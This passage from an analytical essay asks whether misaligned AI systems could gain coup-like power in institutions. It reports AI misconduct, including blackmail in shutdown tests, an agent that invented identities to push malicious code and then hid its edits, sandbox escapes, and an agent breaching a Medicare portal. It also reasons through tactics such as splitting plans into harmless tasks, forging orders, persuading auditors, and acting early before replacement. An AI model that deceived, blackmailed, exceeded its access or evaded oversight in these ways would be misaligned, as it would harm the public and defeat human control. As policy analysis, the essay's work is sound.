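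The July incident fits Davidson's remark in one way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them, and the others did nothing to stop the attack. But most of the others presumably never knew about it. Breaking into a company's computers also requires only one way in. To hold a country, a tenth of its AI systems would need the other nine tenths, and any remaining human soldiers and officials, to stay passive even after the takeover became public. Their chances would depend on what they controlled, and would be much better if they included most of the armed drones.

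If a tenth is enough, copies lose most of their advantage. Suppose again that each person or model has a 50% chance of joining and a 5% chance of informing, and otherwise does neither. The plotter approaches ten, and the last column shows his chance of getting at least one accomplice without anyone reporting him.

| Whom the plotter approaches | Somebody informs | All ten join | At least one joins and nobody informs |
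|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate people | 40% | 0.1% | 60% |
| Five AI models, two copies of each | 23% | 3% | 76% |
| Ten copies of one model | 5% | 50% | 50% |

Copies are far better for a plan that needs everyone, but they are the worst of the three for a plan that needs only one in ten, because they may all refuse. On these numbers, Davidson and colleagues' advice to use several suppliers would cut the chance of a unanimous plot from 50% to 3% but raise the chance of finding at least one accomplice from 50% to 76%.

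Their advice looks much better if the systems are more likely to inform. If the chance of informing rises from 5% to 30% while the chance of joining stays at 50%, the last column becomes 3% for the people and 17% for the five models, but remains 50% for the copies. Variety protects an institution mainly by giving it more potential informers. It does little good if they have no one to tell, as in July 2026.

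All this assumes that models from different developers would make separate decisions, and there is little evidence either way. Flint Ashery and colleagues and Flint and colleagues both used copies of a single model in each group, and the former listed mixed groups among the things to test next. The Hugging Face attack involved two different models, but both came from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. If rival models would give a plotter the same answer because their makers trained them in similar ways, an institution that bought five of them would be close to the bottom row of the table.

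## Whether people would carry out an AI system's instructions

Soldiers usually obey a general because of his post, without asking whether he is right. AI instances can coordinate with each other without any such post, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But in most institutions people still approve payments, unlock doors and drive trucks, so a misaligned system that needed those things done would have to get people to do them.

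An AI system might get people to carry out its instructions in four ways. The institution could tell its staff to take instructions from the system, which is *recognised delegation*. The system could also send instructions in a human superior's name, persuade people, or threaten them. A general can do all four, but he usually just gives the order and can save his arguments and threats for the few officers who hesitate.

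### Instructions that come with the job

When people recognise that their institution has delegated authority to an AI system, they follow its instructions out of routine, much as subordinates follow a senior plotter's orders. For example, a courier who follows the route on his phone is obeying the employer who chose the software, and he would need a reason to stop.

People may not care much whether a rule comes from a machine. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins worth ten cents each. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. A rule told participants to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20 of the $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Among participants who read that ChatGPT had chosen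 the rule, 64.3% obeyed it, compared with 63.9% of those who read that a fellow online worker had chosen it.

Neither ChatGPT nor the online worker had any authority over the participants, who read the rule in the instructions for a paid experiment. Participants may have followed it mainly because the researchers appeared to endorse it, just as office staff follow a delegate's instructions because their manager endorses them. People were more likely to comply if they thought that others would comply and would disapprove of those who didn't. Officers in a coup also look to one another, though they have far more at stake than the $1.20 in the experiment.

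Real offices provide some evidence too. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report an experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomized whether analysts received their lists of cases from a manager or an algorithm. Timely completion was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. Managers use discretion when they match cases to analysts and may have made better lists, so the result needn't mean that analysts resented taking work from software. Adding a suggested completion date, also at random, raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, which suggests that officials respond to small instructions on a form.

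Army officers might be more used to obeying, but they are also supposed to think about what they are told. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within ten seconds. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

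In the easier rounds, where careful looking was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9% for the civilians. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. These percentages are based on trials with correct advice and trials with wrong advice combined. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets cared little whether the advice came from software or a person. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in training.

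An AI system could therefore earn some of a senior officer's credibility through a good test record. But officers would still reject its good advice far more often than they accepted its bad advice. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. The cadets, however, were free to disagree. An army whose standing procedures required officers to accept the system's identifications would get a different result, and Kahn and colleagues say the senior people who wrote the procedures would then be at fault.

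Other studies disagree about how much people mind getting advice from an AI instead of a human. In *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, 538 public managers gave equal weight to AI and human advice about whom to hire. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that people who have to act on advice prefer to get it from a human. In an office, though, an employee's preference may matter less than his manager's. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports on an experiment by researchers in Frankfurt and Berlin, in which managers wanted their decision-makers to follow AI advice even when it was poor. An employee who expects his manager to want the same has a reason to obey an AI system even if he doesn't trust it.

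None of these people thought they were doing anything wrong. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* reports four experiments in which the instructions were plainly unethical. The 1,701 participants were consistently more willing to follow them from a human supervisor than from an AI one. Employees don't reliably obey human supervisors either. Spector's *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions* describes a survey of employees whose bosses had asked them to do something unethical. About a third complied, a third refused and a third complied only in part. One teacher, told to pass a student so that he could play sports, offered to let him make up the missing work.

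Delegation should work best for instructions that look harmless. A misaligned system could therefore divide a harmful plan into ordinary tasks, so that the person who approves a payment and the person who changes a password don't know what their tasks are for. Generals do something similar when they move units whose officers don't know that a coup is under way. The tactic stops working once the plan requires a step that is obviously not routine.

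### A president's orders in Seoul

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol ran into that problem on 3 December 2024, although he was the lawful commander of the armed forces and had more authority than any institution is likely to give an AI system. He declared martial law on late-night television, and heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the decree, and his cabinet had to lift it within hours.

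Yoon later claimed he had only meant to give a warning. The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026) explains why the Seoul Central District Court didn't believe him. The court found that he told the head of the Army Special Warfare Command to break down the parliament's doors quickly and drag out the people inside, meaning the lawmakers. He also told the head of the Capital Defence Command to press on even if parliament voted to end martial law, suggesting that he could declare it a second or third time. The court convicted him of insurrection and gave him a life sentence, which he has appealed.

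The soldiers never dragged the lawmakers out. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said parliament had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified there that he had told reinforcements heading to parliament not to cross a bridge. An officer who holds troops at a bridge hasn't openly defied the president, and can still send them across later if the president seems to be winning.

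Passivity usually helps plotters, but in Seoul it helped parliament, because Yoon's plan required soldiers to use force against lawmakers within an hour or two, while parliament needed only enough members in the chamber to vote. An AI system that needed people to do something drastic would have the same problem as Yoon, and would do much better with a plan that succeeded if everybody did nothing.

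Officials were more willing to obey Yoon when he asked less of them. He had the presidential press secretary for foreign media draft guidance that defended the decree with false claims. The trial court acquitted him on that charge, reasoning that false information in an instruction did not exempt presidential secretaries from their duties. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, the Seoul High Court disagreed and said officials need not follow unlawful instructions. In January 2025, after parliament had suspended his powers, the Presidential Security Service still blocked investigators who came to arrest him.

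Some people both resisted and complied, like Spector's middle third. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo testified that he had tried to talk Yoon out of martial law. An appeals court found that he had also discussed plans to cut off water and electricity to critical media outlets. WFTV's *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Supreme Court has since overturned his conviction for aiding Yoon because prosecutors hadn't proved his intent, but did not challenge the finding about the media outlets.

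An AI system that handled a president's office work could probably get a misleading statement drafted, and might even get visitors turned away at the gate. But if the commander-in-chief couldn't get soldiers to clear a parliament, a system with delegated authority over their paperwork would be unlikely to get them to do it by giving the order in its own name.

### Borrowed names

People might be more likely to carry out an AI system's instructions if the instructions came in a human superior's name rather than the system's own. A system that forged or relayed a superior's orders would borrow his credibility and the obedience people owe him, as Stauffenberg's office did with General Fromm's name in 1944. The recipients wouldn't have to accept a machine's authority, because they wouldn't know a machine was involved.

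*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that human involvement in AI investment advice helped largely because it made the advice more appealing to customers. The study, run with a large European savings bank, gave customers advice either from an AI system alone or from a human adviser working with one. These customers were not deceived about who was involved, but if people respond more to a human's presence than to what the human contributes, an AI system could get much of the benefit by adding a person's name to its advice.

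The clearest real attempt to use false names ended in a refusal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, published its *Incident Report* in August 2026. The report covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of that model's 43 runs, and the other two occurred in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

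In the worst run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files to other people, and one member of the public who suspected the code opened it safely in an isolated environment.

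AISI found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. AISI's setup had made trouble more likely, because it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and a mistake in some prompts led agents to think the task had no legitimate solution. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise would have had less reason to hold back.

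One maintainer's good judgement is weak evidence of how often such pressure would work. It was also easier for him to resist because the invented identities were strangers, not his superiors, and a maintainer expects strangers to propose bad code and is free to say no. A clerk who gets an urgent message from his director's usual address, about a project they discussed yesterday, has much less reason to be suspicious. An embedded system that managed the director's correspondence could send that message without inventing an identity.

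An AI system that emailed a clerk forged orders from the director would mainly have trouble avoiding discovery afterwards. The director might walk past the clerk's desk, or the clerk might ring him because the request seemed odd. The more important the instruction, the more likely someone is to check it, so a system that controlled the email but not the telephones would have little time before it was found out. After discovering one forgery, staff would doubt the genuine orders as well, which might suit a system that wanted confusion but not one that needed people to keep obeying.

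### Persuasion

An AI system can persuade people without holding a senior post. A general's announcement is credible because he is in a position to know, but a persuasive system has to convince people in the conversation itself, which recent AI systems are very good at.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments at the University of Oxford and AISI, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of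 paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The middle column is measured against people who chatted about something non-political. The comparison with coached debaters uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment.)

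The coached debaters had practised against the AI systems that beat them and had seen what those systems would have written in their place, but this didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a debater's length and speed, about 50 words after a minute and a half. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted how far opinions moved. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people were largely unable to tell.

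In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Giving a pound to charity is very different from committing treason, but AI can also persuade people to make choices that are bad for them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as effective when participants believed that a bank with a disclosed interest had provided it. Paid human advisers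 had significantly less influence. These two studies cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at this kind of persuasion, though neither tested it with high stakes.

The officer in the earlier worked example shows how such an advantage could matter in a coup. He resists if he puts the plotters' chance of success below 0.25. If he started at 0.15 and an AI system could raise his estimate by 13 points, as it moved opinions about policy, he would reach 0.28 and stand aside. A champion debater's 8 points would leave him at 0.23, and he would still resist. Nobody has tested whether beliefs about who is winning move as easily as beliefs about policy. They might move more easily, because the officer has no settled opinion on the matter and little time to form one, or less easily, because he might be able to see for himself what is happening.

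When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading would hardly matter to a plotter, because coups are usually over within days. It matters much more to a system that needs people's cooperation for years, although an embedded system could try to renew the effect by talking to the same people every morning.

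Two other limits are more serious. First, the persuaders in these experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may have no advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts. An officer who has heard an eloquent case for standing aside can call his old commander. Second, private conversations don't create common knowledge. A system that convinced a hundred officers one at a time would also have to tell them about one another, and they could check what it said with a few phone calls.

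Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that persuasive systems can't always reach their targets, because messaging services check who is using them. An embedded system would already be past those checks. The researchers are also concerned that a misaligned system could influence the judgement of the people who audit it. This may be the most useful way for such a system to use persuasion, because an auditor is one person who reads a great deal of what the system writes and decides whether something odd is worth reporting.

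### Threats

A general can threaten to end an officer's career because he has power over appointments. An AI system without that power might instead threaten to reveal something it has read. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) describes tests of 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company and read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

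The set-up was highly artificial. The researchers placed the secret next to the shutdown plan and left the model few other ways to stay in operation, and Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the scenario was a test. Telling models not to blackmail anyone reduced the rate but didn't bring it to zero.

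Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never behaved this way in similar tests. However, it sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour is harder to interpret than the older model's bad behaviour.

These experiments measure whether a model will make a threat, but not whether a person would give in. The executive was a fictional character in emails. A real one might tell his wife, his lawyer or the security team, and the company would then learn that its system had blackmailed someone. If each victim had a 20% chance of reporting the threat, a system that blackmailed five people would be exposed about two times in three. Persuasion is safer for the system, because a failed argument looks like an ordinary conversation.

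Threats are therefore a poor way to get an army to act, but they work better for stopping one person from doing something. The executive in the scenario could cancel the shutdown by himself, without explaining why. An auditor could leave a paragraph out of a report. A battalion commander blackmailed over an affair would still need several hundred soldiers to follow him, and the threat would give them no reason to do so.

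### When the recipients are AI agents

All these difficulties come from the people who receive the instructions, and institutions are replacing some of those people with AI agents trained to follow instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes research by Nils Köbis and colleagues that compared people and language models as agents for someone who wanted a die roll or an income reported. When the instruction was honest, both complied more than 96% of the time. When it was to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the people obeyed in the die-roll task, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%.

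Those models are now old, and developers have since put a lot of work into teaching models to refuse. Cheating at dice is also a much smaller offence than a coup, which a model might refuse to help with. The comparison still suggests that an institution loses some resistance to wrongdoing when it replaces a reluctant clerk with an AI system. Of the safeguards Köbis and colleagues tested, the most effective was an explicit instruction from the user not to cheat in that particular task, which a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to give.

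Delegating to a machine also changes how the person giving the order behaves. In the same research, 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. About three quarters were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, but only 12% to 16% were when they could give it a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. An official who would never tell a colonel to arrest the opposition might tell an AI system to "restore order" without asking how it would do so.

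Developers train models to obey their users and to be warier of other text, including instructions from other AI systems, but this training doesn't always work. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. These agents shared a task, so they had their own reasons to cooperate. The agent in the worst run also tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's coding assistants might read and carry them out, but AISI doesn't describe any assistant doing so.

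Human staff will follow a forged order only if it looks like something their superior would say, and even then they may be reluctant. An AI agent may follow the order just because it arrives through a channel the agent treats as its principal's. Anyone who can write to that channel has something close to command authority over the agent, even if nobody intended to give it to them. The distinction between access and authority is therefore much less clear in a ministry staffed by AI agents than in one staffed by clerks.

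Agents can refuse or check orders if their developers train them to. A ministry could require every agent to confirm unusual instructions with a named person through a separate channel, and agents would follow such a rule more consistently than busy clerks do. But somebody has to decide beforehand which instructions count as unusual, or trust the agent to recognise them, as Colonel Cho had to do without a rule about the bridge.

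## Whether an AI system's position can be withdrawn in time

People can refuse an AI system's individual instructions, and an institution that no longer trusts the system can also remove it from its post. Governments can dismiss generals too, but this sometimes sets off the coup they feared. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad and poorly placed to respond. Musharraf's supporters refused to follow the new chief. Within 17 hours they had taken over the main state buildings and arrested both the new chief and Sharif.

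An AI system's managers could disable its accounts in seconds, and no loyal troops would defend it. Whether they would do so in time depends on whether they notice a problem and can still do their work without the system.

### Removing someone who is already strong

Rulers who fear a coup have the best reason to purge powerful officers, but Sudduth (2016) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that they usually don't dare, contrary to many scholars' assumption that they would purge the most. Dismissed officers keep their followers until the ruler's own appointees have taken control, and in the meantime they can attempt a coup.

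In Sudduth's model, the officers have a chance *p*₁ of winning if they strike now, and a chance *p*₂ later if the ruler leaves them alone. A purge of size *c* cuts the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers put up with the purge as long as this is no lower than *p*₁. Suppose they have a 20% chance today but expect 50% next year. The ruler can safely cut next year's chance to 20%, but if he goes further, they do better to strike today. If they already have a 50% chance today, any purge gives them a reason to strike. A ruler can therefore safely purge officers only while they are temporarily weak.

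Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders of authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. For about three years, leaders who had taken power in a coup faced a lower risk of being overthrown in another, because everyone had just seen how much support they had. For about six years, they were also more likely than other dictators to purge the military. More generally, dictators purged more when their estimated coup risk was low for their country. One weakness is that Sudduth had to judge from news reports and histories whether a ruler dismissed an officer for being dangerous or for being bad at his job.

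Rulers also hesitate to remove people they need. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, tracked 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power through coups. Among members who had not helped lead the coup, dictators purged 14.3% of the civilians but only 3.5% of the military and security men. Goldring and Matthews think this is because dictators rely on these men for protection against protesters and foreign enemies. But dictators purged 17.1% of the military and security men who had helped lead the coup. These rates are rough, since they come from only 12, 4 and 14 purges, but they suggest that rulers tolerate men they depend on until those men have shown they are willing to carry out a coup.

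### Cheap to revoke, costly to do without

Musharraf kept his power after Sharif dismissed him because other officers still wanted to follow him, and Sharif couldn't change that. An AI system's access lasts only as long as the institution's computers grant it. Revoking that access takes effect at once, so the system has no time to strike back unless it had some warning or controls the accounts itself. Managers can also switch off a system on a weak suspicion, investigate, and switch it on again the next morning, whereas a general who returns from a mistaken suspension may hold a grudge.

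Managers will be less willing to switch off an AI system if the institution can't work without it. Suppose a ministry suspects that its AI system might do £100 million of damage, which switching it off would prevent. If a day without the system costs £10,000, switching it off is worthwhile when the chance of the damage happening that day is above 0.01%. If the staff who used to do the work have left and a day without the system costs £5 million, the chance has to be above 5%. That threshold is 500 times as high, even though the off-switch works equally well in both cases.

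Dictators have to wait for their officers to become weak before removing them, whereas an AI system is usually easiest to remove when it is new and the people who did its job are still around. That is also when managers know least about how it behaves.

In Sudduth's model, weak officers stay quiet because they expect to be stronger later. A misaligned AI system might instead expect to have no position at all in a year, because AI companies routinely replace their models, often within months. By the same logic, it should act early, even with poor odds, unless it expects its successor to share its goals. An early attempt would harm the institution if it succeeded, but acting on poor odds also makes the system more likely to get caught.

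### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work on their strongest models in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how well an AI company can do without those models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after one escaped its sandbox. OpenAI said it had stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

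OpenAI's September pause was broader. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI suspended both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that on 1 October it also resumed "internal inference", meaning running the models for its own purposes. So OpenAI seems to have taken its best models out of much of their internal work for 11 days, which is closer to dismissing a general than any of the other pauses.

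The company managed without them, but it could presumably still use weaker models. It also relied on AI to end the pause. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they found, then resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported in October.

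Anthropic announced a different sort of delay on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted this. Smaller-scale internal research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Delaying a new model does not take existing ones out of service. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one advanced model, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports. Both steps resemble delaying an officer's promotion to general more than dismissing a general. Sudduth's research suggests that it is easier to act before the candidate has the job.

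*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. UNN says Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back from customers and the company's own staff had led to "costly delays".

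Doing without AI altogether would set a company back far more. According to UNN, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If so, a company that stopped using AI in its research for six months would lose almost three months of progress. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company could still work without AI, but it might lose its lead, and that could be enough for managers to keep a system they had begun to distrust.

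### Eighty-eight days in Australia

An institution can withdraw a system's access in response to misbehaviour only after someone notices the misbehaviour. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal stayed online for nearly three months. Most of these dates come from government emails and text messages released on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in chronological order.

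| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
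| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It opened both public and non-public files in the portal, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

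OpenAI took up to 54 of the 88 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the second period to "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed an inbox for public tips, where the message sat unread for about a day and a half. By August the agent's run had presumably ended, so there was probably nothing left to switch off. The Australian government never had control over the agent and could only close its own portal.

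Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach of the health portal. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. In September, ministers said that the agents' visits to three other Australian sites appeared normal. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has since confirmed its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about unauthorised activity by its agents. Australia's government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering requiring companies to report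 such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

The OpenAI agent had no role in the Australian government, so this case is better evidence on noticing and reporting misbehaviour than on removing an embedded system. An embedded system might be harder to catch. The agent was intruding whenever it opened a non-public file, but a system that handles a ministry's records opens such files all day as part of its work.

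### What outsiders can see

Regulators usually have even less information when an AI company uses a system only internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare how European and American rules treated internal deployment as of January 2026. They find that some rules don't make clear whether internal use counts, that periodic assessments can miss systems that change continuously, and that regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist. Unless someone inside speaks up, internal use doesn't produce the complaints, press coverage and outside research that follow a public release.

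The European Union's AI Act appears to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. But companies must write detailed reports on a model only when they put it on the market. California's SB 53, already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both explicitly mention internal use. Kwon and Casper say these laws require quarterly summaries of that use, but leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined and provide no independent way to check what companies report. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September could have begun and ended between two summaries. A proposed federal law would let officials demand a company's code and data, but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

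The state laws also set incident-reporting deadlines of 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. If the Medicare breach had counted as a reportable incident and the deadlines had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August in New York and 27 August in California, respectively 26 and 14 days before it told Australia. But the reports would have gone to American officials, and neither deadline would have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

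Outsiders often depend on employees instead. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't easily check their claims. California's law protects some employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law.

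Inspectors inside the company would see more than outsiders do. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. UA.News reports that Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments before internal use and to give independent experts the same access as employees. As of early December these requirements are still proposals, so outsiders mostly see what a company agrees to show them.

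### Records and the time it takes to read them

Someone looking for a disloyal AI system has an advantage over someone looking for a disloyal general, because AI systems leave records of much of what they do, while officers can plot over dinner and leave no trace. OpenAI found the Medicare breach weeks later by searching old records for misbehaviour. Once reviewers know what to look for, they can search the records of every instance, and the company can then restrict all the instances at once.

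OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, too many for people to read. Reading two billion at one minute each would take one person about 17,000 working years. OpenAI therefore has AI models do much of the reading. Information Age reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised processors. Using models for review creates another form of dependence, because a company that switched off all its models would lose most of its ability to find out what they had done. A misaligned model might also mislead the people relying on its review, a possibility that METR's and Redwood Research's investigators couldn't rule out after the Hugging Face attack.

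A review that takes weeks can stop a system that gathers influence over months, if some of the system's actions look wrong in the records. But it would be too slow for anything that is over in a day, as Musharraf's coup was. For those cases, an institution needs limits that apply before anyone is suspicious, such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. That may be too short, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. However, OpenAI began its big review only after the July attack and might now be quicker.

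Limits and reviews will achieve little if managers depend on the system too much to act on what the reviews find. OpenAI's 11 days without its best models were an unplanned rehearsal for removing them. A ministry could hold planned rehearsals by switching off its AI system for a day every few months and having its staff, or another supplier's system, do the work. Each rehearsal would cause some disruption, but staff would stay in practice, and the ministry would know how much it depended on the system before it had a reason to distrust it.

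## Which forms of access come closest to command authority

A ministry that wants to practise working without AI can't switch off every system at once, so it has to decide which roles to worry about first. Six roles cover most of what AI systems do, or might soon do, inside institutions: advising leaders, handling messages, running a laboratory's infrastructure, directing other AI agents, training and evaluating successor models, and operating weapons. Each has a rough human counterpart, though an AI system may do a person's job without the authority that usually comes with it.

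### Advisers and chiefs of staff

An adviser influences which facts and options a leader considers, and then the leader decides. Some leaders have already given AI a part in this. Stix and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying "I think with AI and work with my colleagues". Nadella was describing something he consults, but an embedded adviser would go further by preparing his briefing every morning and choosing its contents before he asked anything.

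An AI adviser that persuades a minister to sign an order has an advantage over an AI that forges one, because the order is genuine and the minister will confirm it if a suspicious official calls. But the adviser depends on persuading one person, who probably has other advisers and is unlikely to agree to his own removal.

A system that drafts, filters and routes an institution's messages is closer to a chief of staff, which was Stauffenberg's post. It affects what everyone reads, in what words and how soon. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan for Grok, his company's AI system, to read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, and match them to users. That would give Grok enormous reach, but the network's users, unlike officials in a ministry, don't take orders from one another through it. In government, the algorithm that assigned cases to analysts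 in Peru's environmental agency did a small part of a chief of staff's job, but it didn't carry a superior's orders or decide what he read.

### Three jobs in a laboratory

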